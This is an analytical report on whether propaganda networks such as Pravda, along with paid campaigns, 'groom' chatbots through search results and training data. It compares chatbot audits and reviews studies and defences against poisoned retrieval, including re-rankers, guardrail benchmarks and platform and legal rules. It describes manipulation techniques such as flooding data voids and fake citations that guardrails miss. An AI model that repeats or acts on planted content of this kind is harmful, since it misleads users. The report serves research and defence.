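Few researchers would plant false claims about a war to test chatbots, but they can ask chatbots about claims that propagandists have already published. Most of this work concerns Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, suggested that the network's operators were mass-publishing propaganda so that language models would absorb it, and called the practice "LLM grooming". Two chatbot audits published later that year reached very different conclusions about whether it works.

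### A large network with few readers

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. A Crimean firm called TigerWeb runs it, according to the Russian-affairs site Riddle. The network publishes only articles copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, which it translates by machine and posts on sites for particular countries, languages or leaders. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counts 97 sites at 182 web addresses.

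The usual estimate of the network's output is 3.6 million articles a year. The researchers got it by counting the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours, an average of 213 each, and scaling up to 97 sites and a full year. The estimate is very rough. One Serbian-language site published more than half the articles in the sample, and without it the same method gives about two million a year. But the sample did not include the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

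The figure is therefore a projection from a few days in early 2025, and it counts many copies of the same articles. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) presents it as the number published in 2024 and states that all this material is now part of what Western AI systems produce, which nobody has measured.

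Hardly anyone reads the sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds, and the network's median Telegram channel had eight subscribers.

### The grooming argument

The argument that the network is grooming language models depends on five claims:

1. The operators built the sites for machines, not people.
2. The sites' text reaches language models, through training or search.
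3. Chatbots repeat it.
4. They repeat it because there is so much of it, and not because other sources are lacking.
5. The effect lasts.

Evidence for one claim may do little to support the others. For example, if a chatbot links to a Pravda article, the article has clearly reached the chatbot, but publishing one copy might have worked as well as publishing a thousand.

### Who the sites are for

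The American Sunlight Project infers that the sites aren't meant for human readers, mainly because they are so poorly made. They have no search function, their pages often fail to scroll, and their machine translations contain obvious mistakes, such as "BRIKS" for the BRICS group of countries. Russian propagandists have spent heavily on winning human audiences elsewhere, so the researchers think they would have built better sites if they had wanted people to read them.

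The researchers also say that the network began in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, but elsewhere in their report they date its founding to early 2022. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, puts the launch in April 2022, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. If either earlier date is right, the operators cannot have started the network in response to ChatGPT, though they may have changed their aims later.

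Other motives are plausible. The American Sunlight Project itself suggests the operators may want other websites to pick up their articles, or may hope people will believe a claim after seeing it in several places. The Atlantic Council thinks they are probably trying to get around sanctions on Russian news outlets. *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* mentions a theory that the network is a performance, meant to show Western observers how influential Russia is.

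Supporters of the grooming argument often quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that at least one propagandist in Moscow had this ambition, but it did not come from the network's operators, whose purpose is still a matter of inference.

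### A contract to influence GPT

In another case, the intent to influence chatbots is documented. In September 2025 Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, registered his company Clock Tower X under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people to disclose certain work for foreign governments. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) quotes his contract with the Israeli foreign ministry, which provides for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using websites to influence ChatGPT and Claude, and defended the work as transparent.

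By July 2026 the contract was worth $46.5 million, and most of the sites averaged a few hundred visitors a month, according to Quincy Institute's *Israel is paying millions to train AI chatbots* (2026). Much of the money presumably went to things other than the sites. The original contract required at least 80 per cent of the content to suit young people on platforms such as TikTok and Instagram, and set a target of 50 million views a month for paid media.

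The websites respond quickly to events. Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) describes how, within days of the American and Israeli attack on Iran in late February 2026, the sites published articles saying Iranians had celebrated the strikes.

There is some evidence that chatbots use the sites. When the news outlet Drop Site asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, it answered "Yes" and listed one of Parscale's websites as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited his sites. People have written a great deal about military cooperation between the two countries, so it is not an obvious data void, though few pages may address Drop Site's exact question. These are only a few queries, and Perplexity might have given the same answer without the site.

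Every site carries a notice that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of Israel, but someone who reads only a chatbot's one-word answer will not see it.

The case makes the grooming theory somewhat more believable, because it proves that a government has paid for little-read websites in order to influence chatbots. It isn't evidence of what TigerWeb's owners want.

### How Pravda's articles reach chatbots

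The influence of propaganda sites on chatbots through web search is well documented. In March 2025, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reported that chatbots, Wikipedia articles, and the notes X users add to misleading posts were citing the network. The network's claims could also enter training data through Wikipedia, since a developer that blocks the Pravda sites will probably still train on Wikipedia.

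Evidence that these sites influence chatbots through training data is much weaker. DFRLab found the network's pages in Common Crawl but could not test whether any model had learned them, and ordinary duplicate filters should remove many of the copies.

### Why one audit found 33 per cent and another 5

NewsGuard's audit, by Sadeghi and Blachez, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5 per cent of answers, debunked them in 48.2 per cent and gave no clear verdict in 18.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Seven of the ten cited the network's articles, according to The Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025).

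In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates. They entered 13 prompts into each of four chatbots, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) linked to a Pravda site.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
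| Chatbots | Ten, including Mistral's, Meta's and You.com's | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Claims | 15 that the Pravda network had spread | Five from NewsGuard, three widely debunked, five found only in Pravda articles |
| Scoring | Repeated, debunked or inconclusive | Supported or not supported |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33.5% | 5% |

The choice of claims explains only part of the gap. Reputable media had widely debunked three of the claims that Alyukov and colleagues used, which lowered their average rate of false answers. But the chatbots they tested gave 160 answers about NewsGuard's five claims. Even if all 21 false answers were among these, the rate would be only 13 per cent.

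The choice of chatbots may matter more. If the four chatbots covered by both audits had also scored 5 per cent in NewsGuard's test, the other six would have had to repeat false claims in more than half their answers to produce the overall result. That rate would be high, but the failures that *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) shows in screenshots all come from the chatbots of Mistral, You.com and Meta, which Alyukov and colleagues did not test.

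The timing of the second audit probably helped the chatbots, since it took place nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its results, which the press covered widely. By then, a search for one of the claims NewsGuard tested could have turned up articles debunking it, and developers had had time to block the Pravda sites.

The two sides disagree about the prompts. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past chatbots' safety filters, and did not publish the full set. Sadeghi describes NewsGuard's method as realistic, with testers posing as people such as a voter or a worried parent. Outsiders would need the full set of prompts to decide who is right.

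Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. The Decoder's breakdown suggests otherwise, because debunked claims had their own category. Alyukov and colleagues were themselves lenient in scoring about ten answers that presented a Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which they counted as not supporting the claim. Counting those answers as supporting it would raise the rate only to about 7.5 per cent.

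No one has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users encounter Russian disinformation, because both teams chose in advance which falsehoods to ask about.

NewsGuard's figure also has no baseline. In mid-2024, the company found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a different Russian operation, Storm-1516, in 31.75 per cent of answers. The rate for claims spread by the Pravda network, 33.5 per cent, is only slightly higher, so it can't show how much the network's millions of copies increase repetition of its claims.

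The lower figure of 5 per cent does not show how much the chatbots differed. Nearly all the links to Pravda sites came from Copilot, which may have linked to the network in about four out of ten of its 80 answers to the ten narrower prompts. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link as support. The others may have come from different websites, from training or from a tendency to agree with the question, and counting links cannot show which.

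### Audits from 2026

Later audits confirm that some chatbots repeat Russian propaganda, but the rate varies widely by model and language. In January 2026 a project called Policy Genome published the results of asking six chatbots seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok were mostly reliable, though they sometimes treated settled facts as open to debate. DeepSeek did well in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian it endorsed propaganda in 29 per cent of its answers (probably two of the seven) and gave misleading facts in 14 per cent (probably one).

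Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, mostly gave the Kremlin's position when answering in Russian. When the researchers asked it in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, it first answered correctly, then replaced its answer with a refusal. That looks like censorship by Yandex, and planted web pages cannot explain it.

In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) asked four open models about ten disputed wartime subjects, including Crimea and the killings at Bucha. Developers had adapted all four from the same base model for different language communities. When asked in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian speakers resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian speakers rejected it most firmly. Because the models shared a base model, the differences must have come from later training rather than from the amount of propaganda in the original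 web text.

The British think tank Demos tested whether five models would repeat claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by the EU and the United States. Its researchers asked the models in English, German and French about 50 claims from ten of the group's articles, including one that Ukraine was using dead soldiers in meat products. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6 per cent of answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52 per cent rejected or debunked them. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.

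The test does not show how well current chatbots would do, because the OpenAI model in it, GPT-4.1 Mini, was available only to developers and OpenAI has since retired it. The result is still relevant to the role of volume, because all the claims came from ten articles by one organisation. They may have reached chatbots without anything like Pravda's output, although other sites could have copied them.

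### Flooding or a lack of other sources

Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain the links to Pravda better than grooming does. They argue that if flooding worked, links to the network would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, all 34 links appeared in answers to the narrow prompts, and none appeared in the 96 answers about widely debunked claims.

This is good evidence that competing sources protect a chatbot, but it does not rule out flooding as an explanation. Extra copies of a claim should have the most effect where few other sources cover the topic, so both explanations predict more links in answers to obscure questions.

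Alyukov and colleagues also argue that the network's operators do not seem to be targeting voids deliberately, because the network copies pro-Kremlin articles whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes this much would still fill many voids by accident.

Sadeghi accepts that voids matter, but believes propagandists create and exploit them. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen and claimed that a Russian strike had killed him while he was training Ukrainian forces. Almost nothing else online matched the name, and several chatbots repeated the story. An invented product works the same way, and one article might have been enough to get the story repeated.

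Her main evidence for flooding is a May 2025 NewsGuard audit, in which some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the false claims, citing other Russian propaganda instead. She concludes that it matters how thoroughly a claim has spread, not which site a chatbot cites. But the result also weakens the case against the Pravda network in particular, because if chatbots repeat the same claims without its pages, its copies may have made little difference.

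Sadeghi's article predates the paper by Alyukov and colleagues, so it does not respond to their criticisms. She repeated the one-in-three finding in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* in June 2026 without addressing those criticisms.

Results from smaller languages fit the data-void explanation. Sadeghi describes tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. She attributes this to the small amount of reliable material in those languages.

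Russian-language prompts produce 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as English prompts do, according to *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026). This is partly because those outlets publish in Russian. Across 16 countries, chatbots asked questions in the national language cited state-controlled outlets almost exactly in proportion to their web traffic. They cited comparable commercial outlets only 0.61 times as often as traffic would predict, perhaps because more of those outlets block crawlers or charge readers. The absence of competitors may therefore help state media as much as its own output does.

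Li and colleagues tested what happens when a model reads state media before answering. They gave four older models questions about 251 disputed territories, along with relevant articles. When the articles came only from outlets in the country whose language the question was in, the models' answers varied more between languages than when the articles came from all the countries in the dispute. Including articles from all the countries did not make the answers more accurate, however. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with Wikipedia, which may not be neutral on disputed borders.

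### State media in training data

The best evidence that propaganda can change a model through training concerns Chinese state media, not the Pravda network. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set, for text that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64 per cent of the total but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named certain political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, because so many other sites had copied the text.

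To test the effect of scripted articles, Waight and colleagues continued training Llama 2, an older Meta model with 13 billion parameters, on 6,400 of them. They then trained it further as an assistant in English. When asked in Chinese about China's government, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

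Commercial models show a similar pattern. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that were not about China. Across 37 countries, models also tended to give more favourable answers about governments in the local language where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the commercial tests on newer models.

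No single part of this work is conclusive. Chinese writing may be more favourable to China for reasons other than propaganda, and Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before the experiment, so new text could easily influence it. Together, though, the results are strong evidence that state media already affects what models learn.

These findings do not show that grooming works. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, since the Chinese government was trying to persuade people rather than language models. The government floods the Chinese web with its own views and, unlike the Pravda network, can also remove competing text by censoring critics.

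This research is also the best reason to expect lasting effects, since what a model learns in training is harder to remove than a search result. But blocking the Pravda network in search is not simple either because, as Sadeghi points out, the network keeps adding new web addresses. No study has followed the same Pravda claims through several generations of models.

### How to separate the two explanations

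The evidence supports the claims that Pravda's text reaches chatbots through search and that some chatbots repeat it. The operators' purpose is uncertain, and no one has shown a lasting effect. It is also unknown whether the volume of text matters, but an experiment could largely settle that.

Researchers could build a private search index containing real Pravda articles and reliable reporting on the same subjects. For each false claim, they would include zero, one or 100 copies of a Pravda article making it, along with either zero or ten reliable articles. If flooding matters, 100 copies should produce more false answers than one, even when reliable articles are present. If the lack of other sources matters instead, one copy should produce nearly as many false answers as 100, and adding the reliable articles should remove most of the effect. Researchers could use the runs with zero copies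 to measure how often a model agrees with a false claim simply because the user mentioned it.

Both explanations may be partly right. In Liu and colleagues' test with invented technologies, more articles led to more citations, so volume seems to help even when a topic has little other coverage. But a private index can't reproduce how a commercial search engine ranks pages or removes duplicates. To tell how much each explanation matters, researchers would need to ask real chatbots the same questions for months, recording how many copies and how many reliable articles were online each time.

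Testing whether the pages influence models through training requires a different experiment. A developer could train two small models on the same text, adding the Pravda network's pages for only one of them, and then question both with search switched off. TildeOpen's developers have already done part of this work by trying to identify the network's pages to exclude them.

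## What developers, search companies and regulators can do

Developers can remove planted text from training data, search companies can stop returning it, and regulators can punish the people who publish it. Each measure lets some planted text through, and the stricter ones also remove legitimate pages.

### Cleaning training data

If the extraction program marked comments, a developer could start by scoring them separately from the rest of the page or dropping them. A planted comment would then no longer benefit from the quality of the article above it. Dropping comments would lose useful text, since replies are most of the content on a forum. Scoring them separately would lose less, but well-written false comments would still pass. Neither method would stop planted articles, product lists or press releases.

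Developers could also train less on pages where anyone can post. Suppose a training set contains 250 planted posts about a product and 1,000 ordinary passages from edited sites. In the simplified formula n/(n + N), the probability of the planted answer tends towards 250/1,250, or 20 per cent. If the developer samples open sites at a tenth of the normal rate, the planted posts count as 25 and the probability falls to 25/1,025, or 2.4 per cent. An invented name has no ordinary passages, so the formula gives 1 at either rate, though the model has fewer chances to learn the claim at the lower rate. A rule based only on who can post also wouldn't reduce the weight of what a site's owner publishes. RT and the Pravda sites would keep full weight because strangers can't post on them.

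Comparing crawls from different months can reveal text that suddenly multiplies, as the Pravda network's pages did in Common Crawl. A developer could also wait until a passage has appeared in several crawls before using it. That would catch most Wikipedia vandalism, but it would delay a lot of honest material, since about 30 per cent of the addresses in the February 2026 crawl were new to the archive. It also wouldn't stop planted text that stays online, such as the bixonimania preprints, which were up for well over a year.

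Finally, developers can exclude networks that researchers have already exposed, as TildeOpen's developers tried to do with the Pravda sites. But a list of web addresses misses new sites and copies on sites outside the network. Waight and colleagues found most copies of Chinese state-scripted articles outside known government and news sites. Searching for the text itself finds more copies, but it can miss those that have been translated or reworded.

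### Removing what gets through

A search company can quickly block a page by deleting or demoting its entry in the index. A developer can't find and delete a page's contribution to a model, because training on the page slightly changes weights that the model also uses for everything else. Further training can suppress a claim, but the claim may come back when someone words the question differently, so only retraining without the page is certain to work.

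Even in search, blocking has not always worked immediately. Lily Ray, the search specialist who gave Germain the idea for the hot-dog page, found that articles Google had penalised could still appear in AI Overviews about two months later, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can Show Sites With Manual Actions In AI Overviews*. Search Engine Roundtable later reported that another specialist, Glenn Gabe, had found a newly penalised site missing from both AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Gabe thinks Google has fixed the delay, but Google has not been quoted confirming it.

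The competition-law scholars Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi point out in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026) that reposts and stored copies can keep a false claim in circulation after its author deletes the original. They recommend testing repeatedly over time to judge whether a clean-up has worked, since a single chatbot answer proves little.

### Filters between the search and the answer

After a search returns a planted page, the chatbot's developer can still keep it from the model. Many systems re-rank the results before passing the best ones on, and some defences work at this point. One, GRADA, re-ranks pages by how they relate to one another, according to Li and colleagues in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*. This should help when most of the results are honest and the planted page differs from them. It would probably help less with an invented product described on only one page, or with a hundred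 copies of the same propaganda article.

Developers can also add guardrails, which are ready-made filters for harmful text. *Counter-GEO-Bench* tests whether they stop planted falsehoods. For each of 247 questions, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite one of five search results in two ways. One version kept the facts and improved the presentation, as an honest publisher might. The other added a false claim and supported it with tricks such as invented authorities and fake citations. Three open models then answered the questions, and a judge model gave one point for asserting the false claim and half a point for hedging it or presenting it alongside the truth. The table shows the average scores.

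| Defence | What it looks for in retrieved passages | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7% |
| Granite Guardian | Harmful content | 54.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Breaches of safety categories | 52.5% |
| C-GEO Guard | Resemblance to known manipulative rewrites | 29.2% |

Granite Guardian's small improvement could be due to chance. It and Llama Guard flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the passages from the distorted pages, because a false statement in polite, informative prose breaks none of their rules.

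A third guardrail, NeMo Self-Check, prompts the model to check whether the retrieved pages support its answer. A planted page that makes a false claim supports an answer that repeats it. With one model, the guardrail blocked 3.2 per cent of answers under attack and 4.9 per cent of answers based on clean pages. With another, it blocked 98.4 per cent of answers based on clean pages.

C-GEO Guard is a filter built for this problem. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, then blocks the passage if it is close enough to the average of any known type of manipulative rewrite. Its training examples included honest rewrites of the same pages so that it could learn to distinguish them from manipulative ones. Answer quality was 4.48 out of 5 with the filter and 4.49 without it. The filter also worked on rewrites by a different model, GPT-5.5, but about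 half of the attacks' success remained. It does not check facts, and a false claim stated plainly, without a fake expert, might be harder for it to detect.

Li and colleagues consider a more difficult case, in which the rewritten page contains nothing false. The first part of their defence, GEO Defender, adjusts a re-ranker using sets of three pages: an original, the same page after a GEO rewrite, and another relevant page. It trains the re-ranker to put both untouched pages above the rewritten one. For each page, it measures

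r = log(p_new / p_old),

where p_old and p_new are the page's share of the ranking probability before and after the adjustment. If the rewritten page falls from 0.30 to 0.10, its r is about −1.1. If the original rises from 0.20 to 0.30, its r is about 0.4. Training widens this gap while keeping r similar for the two untouched pages, so that one honest page doesn't gain at the other's expense.

The second part is written advice that the system adds to the model's prompt. It describes warning signs and honest pages that look suspicious. Another model improves the advice by comparing the defence's successes with its failures. Across seven GEO methods and five models, the average attack success rate fell from 50.32 to 6.20 per cent, and the models kept 94.12 per cent of their use of benign evidence.

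That is a large improvement, but nobody had rewritten the benign pages used to train the re-ranker. A company that used the same GEO methods to present accurate information more clearly would produce the kind of page that the re-ranker learns to demote.

### Rewarding facts as well as punishing tricks

Publishers will also adapt to whatever defence they face. In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) simulated this over five rounds of shopping searches. A seller's program kept rewriting pages to win citations, while the search system warned its model about manipulation. The pages picked up unsupported claims and became worse than the originals, and the warnings soon lost most of their effect.

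Their mathematical analysis explains why a harsher penalty may not help. It gives each page a level of quality and a level of manipulation, with a correlation of ρ between them. In simplified notation, the best penalty for the search company is

α = max(0, (B − Cρ)/D).

Here B measures how far a penalty reduces manipulated citations, C the harm from suppressing good pages by mistake, and D how quickly a stronger penalty stops being worthwhile. If B is 0.6 and both C and D are 1, the best penalty is 0.4 when ρ is 0.2, and it falls to zero once ρ reaches 0.6. Good pages also contain statistics, references and clear headings, so ρ may well be high.

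Xu and colleagues' system therefore gives pages credit as well as penalties. It compares a page with its earlier version, counts the checkable facts that the rewrite has made more prominent, and lowers the page's suspicion score for them, up to a limit. In their example, a page about earbuds earns credit for giving the battery life, sweat resistance and weight, but none for calling the product "industry-leading". The system moves suspicious pages down the list without removing any. On three sets of questions, it beat the best existing defence by an average of 12.1 points on a score that combines protection with usefulness.

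In this system, though, "checkable" means only that the earlier version of the page supports the statement. If the seller had made up the battery life on the earlier page, the rewrite would still get the credit. A page with no earlier version gets a suspicion score of zero, as Burke's new site for an imaginary deodorant would have.

### What a strict filter does to small publishers

Even an accurate filter can harm many honest publishers, because most pages are not planted. Suppose one page in a thousand is planted, and a filter catches 90 per cent of planted pages but wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones. Among 100,000 pages, it would catch 90 planted pages and flag 1,998 honest ones.

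Wrongly flagging a large company's page would have little effect, because shops, newspapers and customers also describe its products. A small manufacturer may have the only page about what it makes, so one wrong flag could remove the product from AI answers. Its website may also closely resemble a planted one, with a few pages, a single author and no outside coverage. Ranking such a page lower, as Xu and colleagues do, is less harmful than blocking it, since the model can still use it when nothing else answers the question.

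### Google's rules for AI answers

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the definition of spam in its search policies. The old definition covered attempts to deceive users or manipulate Google into ranking content highly, and the new one adds attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search (Schwartz, *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*). PPC Land notes that this applies existing rules to AI answers rather than creating new ones. Google published a guide to optimising pages for its AI features on the same day, according to its *Latest documentation updates*, so it evidently accepts some optimisation.

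Several of Google's existing spam rules fit planted content well. They forbid publishing large numbers of unhelpful pages to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them, and spreading those pages across several sites to hide how many there are. They also cover spam that users post on forums. Google can demote or remove a site automatically, or a reviewer can impose a penalty called a manual action. Since Google builds its AI answers on its ordinary ranking systems, a page that it demotes or removes from the results should also become less likely to appear in an answer.

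The policy does not bind OpenAI or Anthropic, and it has no effect on text already in a training set. It may still affect other chatbots indirectly. Ray expects pages that fall in Google's results to become less visible in any chatbot that uses those results, probably including ChatGPT.

It is hard to tell how much Google has enforced the policy against planted content. Search Engine Land reports Ray's finding that several software and business-services companies lost 30 to 50 per cent of their search visibility within weeks in early 2026. The losses were concentrated in their blogs and guides, many of which contained dozens or hundreds of lists ranking the publisher first. The pattern suggests Google acted against such lists, but the company had not confirmed any update at the time.

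Google's August spam update reportedly focused on mass-produced AI text (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*). In October, Google extended its guidelines to a new category of user-generated spam (Montti, 2026, *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*). To learn whether these changes work, researchers would have to count planted claims in AI answers before and after each one. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) describes a Cornell Tech paper on the difficulty of stopping manipulation at the source. One obvious difficulty is that the same forums and open publishing sites carry both planted and honest posts.

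The companies' statements are fairly general. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026), a Google spokesperson told The Verge that the company knows about low-quality lists and has robust protections against common forms of manipulation in Search and Gemini. Google's *AI Overviews* (2024) was more specific, saying the company had limited satire and had restricted user-generated content where it could give misleading advice. Germain's hot-dog page still got through two years later. Anthropic lists general cleaning methods for Sonnet 5.5. It is unclear whether planted posts contributed to the fall in ChatGPT's links to Reddit.

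### Why the penalty is weaker in Europe

Google penalizes site reputation abuse, which means placing pages on a trusted site to borrow its ranking. Since 30 August 2026, this penalty, called a manual action, has affected results only for people searching from outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). For searches within the area, Google may instead treat the part of the site containing those pages as separate and let it rank on its own merits over time.

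Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says the company changed the policy after discussions with the European Commission. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms, requires Google to rank other businesses' pages on fair and non-discriminatory terms. In November 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into whether the policy was unfairly demoting news publishers, some of which earn money by hosting partners' commercial pages. Because Google also sells advertising, regulators have reason to be wary when it decides which of its competitors' commercial pages are spam. Google argues that applying the act too broadly could prevent it from dealing with real threats to its search results.

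In one of Google's examples, a well-known business publication hosts an unsigned article that promotes cannabidiol oils and was copied from an online marketplace. Google would probably act against this page for a reader in New York, but for a reader in Paris it could only reclassify that part of the site, which would not immediately lose the publication's ranking signals. A page planted on a newspaper's site may therefore benefit from the newspaper's reputation for longer in Europe, and AI answers that depend on the same rankings could differ by region.

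### China after the broadcast

China's market regulator made AI-generated advertising a priority in January 2026, two months before the state broadcaster CCTV exposed the fictitious Apollo-9 wristband. But lawyers disagreed about how well existing law covered GEO. Shen Cheng, a partner at the law firm JunHe, said the law did not specify whether feeding content to chatbots counted as advertising (陈, 2026, *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞*).

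Shen compared the situation to paid search results before the death of Wei Zexi. Wei, a student with cancer, had spent nearly 200,000 yuan on an outdated treatment at a hospital that ranked highly on Baidu. China then classed paid search results as advertising and required search engines to label them. A similar rule for chatbots would be harder to follow, because the payment goes to a GEO firm and the chatbot's developer may not know about it.

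*Regulating AI Marketing In China* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most authorities and commentators thought existing laws on advertising, unfair competition and consumer protection already covered such practices. Officials in Beijing's Chaoyang district have since used the unfair competition law, fining a GEO firm, Baifu Technology, 50,000 yuan (about $7,400) in June 2026. The firm had invented a score of 99.6, a 49 per cent market share and a 99 per cent renewal rate, and spread these figures online to improve its own position in AI answers. Inspectors also found six award plaques on its office wall, which the firm said it had bought for 2,400 yuan, according to *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元* (杨, 2026).

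In October, Shenzhen's regulator announced that it had fined a small firm the same amount, 50,000 yuan. The firm had tested what chatbots prefer to cite, then published invented industry scores on several platforms. The regulator treated this as false promotion. In the Beijing case, officials also considered that the invented figures had interfered with the normal operation of AI search, according to *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款*, an article on the technology site IT之家.

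Interference is much harder to prove than false promotion. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi explain that regulators can punish an invented ranking without showing that a chatbot repeated it or that anyone believed it. To prove interference, regulators need evidence of the technical method and its effects, and a chatbot that quotes a false claim has not necessarily malfunctioned in the legal sense. Chen and Zhu would hold clients mainly responsible for the falsehoods they order, without excusing the GEO firms that publish them. They also want clients and firms to keep records of what they published and where.

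Two Chinese court cases involved practices similar to GEO, but neither concerned chatbots' answers. In Wuxi, a software company used AI to write large numbers of reviews of a competitor's product, with links to its own, so that the reviews would appear in search results. The court found that this both polluted data and diverted customers, according to Mondaq's *AI를 이용한 타인 제품 허위 평가 기사 날조•편승 트래픽 유도 행위의 부정경쟁*. China's Supreme People's Court later chose the case as a model, although the award was only 3,000 yuan, as 荔枝新闻's *关注！用AI写竞品测评引流被判赔3000* (2026) reports. In Hangzhou, a court ordered two companies to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan over a tool that mass-produced fake product recommendations. The companies argued that the tool was neutral, but the court looked at how they had designed and sold it, according to People's Daily Online's *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*.

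The industry also published its own voluntary standard in September 2026. The five-part standard covers how to measure GEO's results, which promises a contract may include and where manipulation begins. Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* suggests that one motive was to get ahead of stricter government rules.

None of this has ended the trade. 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found in June that the broadcast had made more people aware of the trade. Some sellers had changed their wording and now offered to improve how accurately AI models understood a brand.

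### American rules on reviews

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials has been in force since October 2024. It bans fake reviews, including AI-written ones attributed to customers who do not exist, and restricts undisclosed reviews by company insiders. It also forbids businesses from presenting review sites they control as independent. Under the commission's older guides on endorsements, people who are paid to recommend a product should disclose the connection. Google added a guideline against fake reviews and undisclosed paid ones in July 2026.

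These rules cover much of what Reddit's moderators complain about, if investigators can identify who wrote the posts. They are less useful against a company that openly publishes a list ranking itself first, because they apply to the advertiser and do not require a chatbot to repeat the disclosure.
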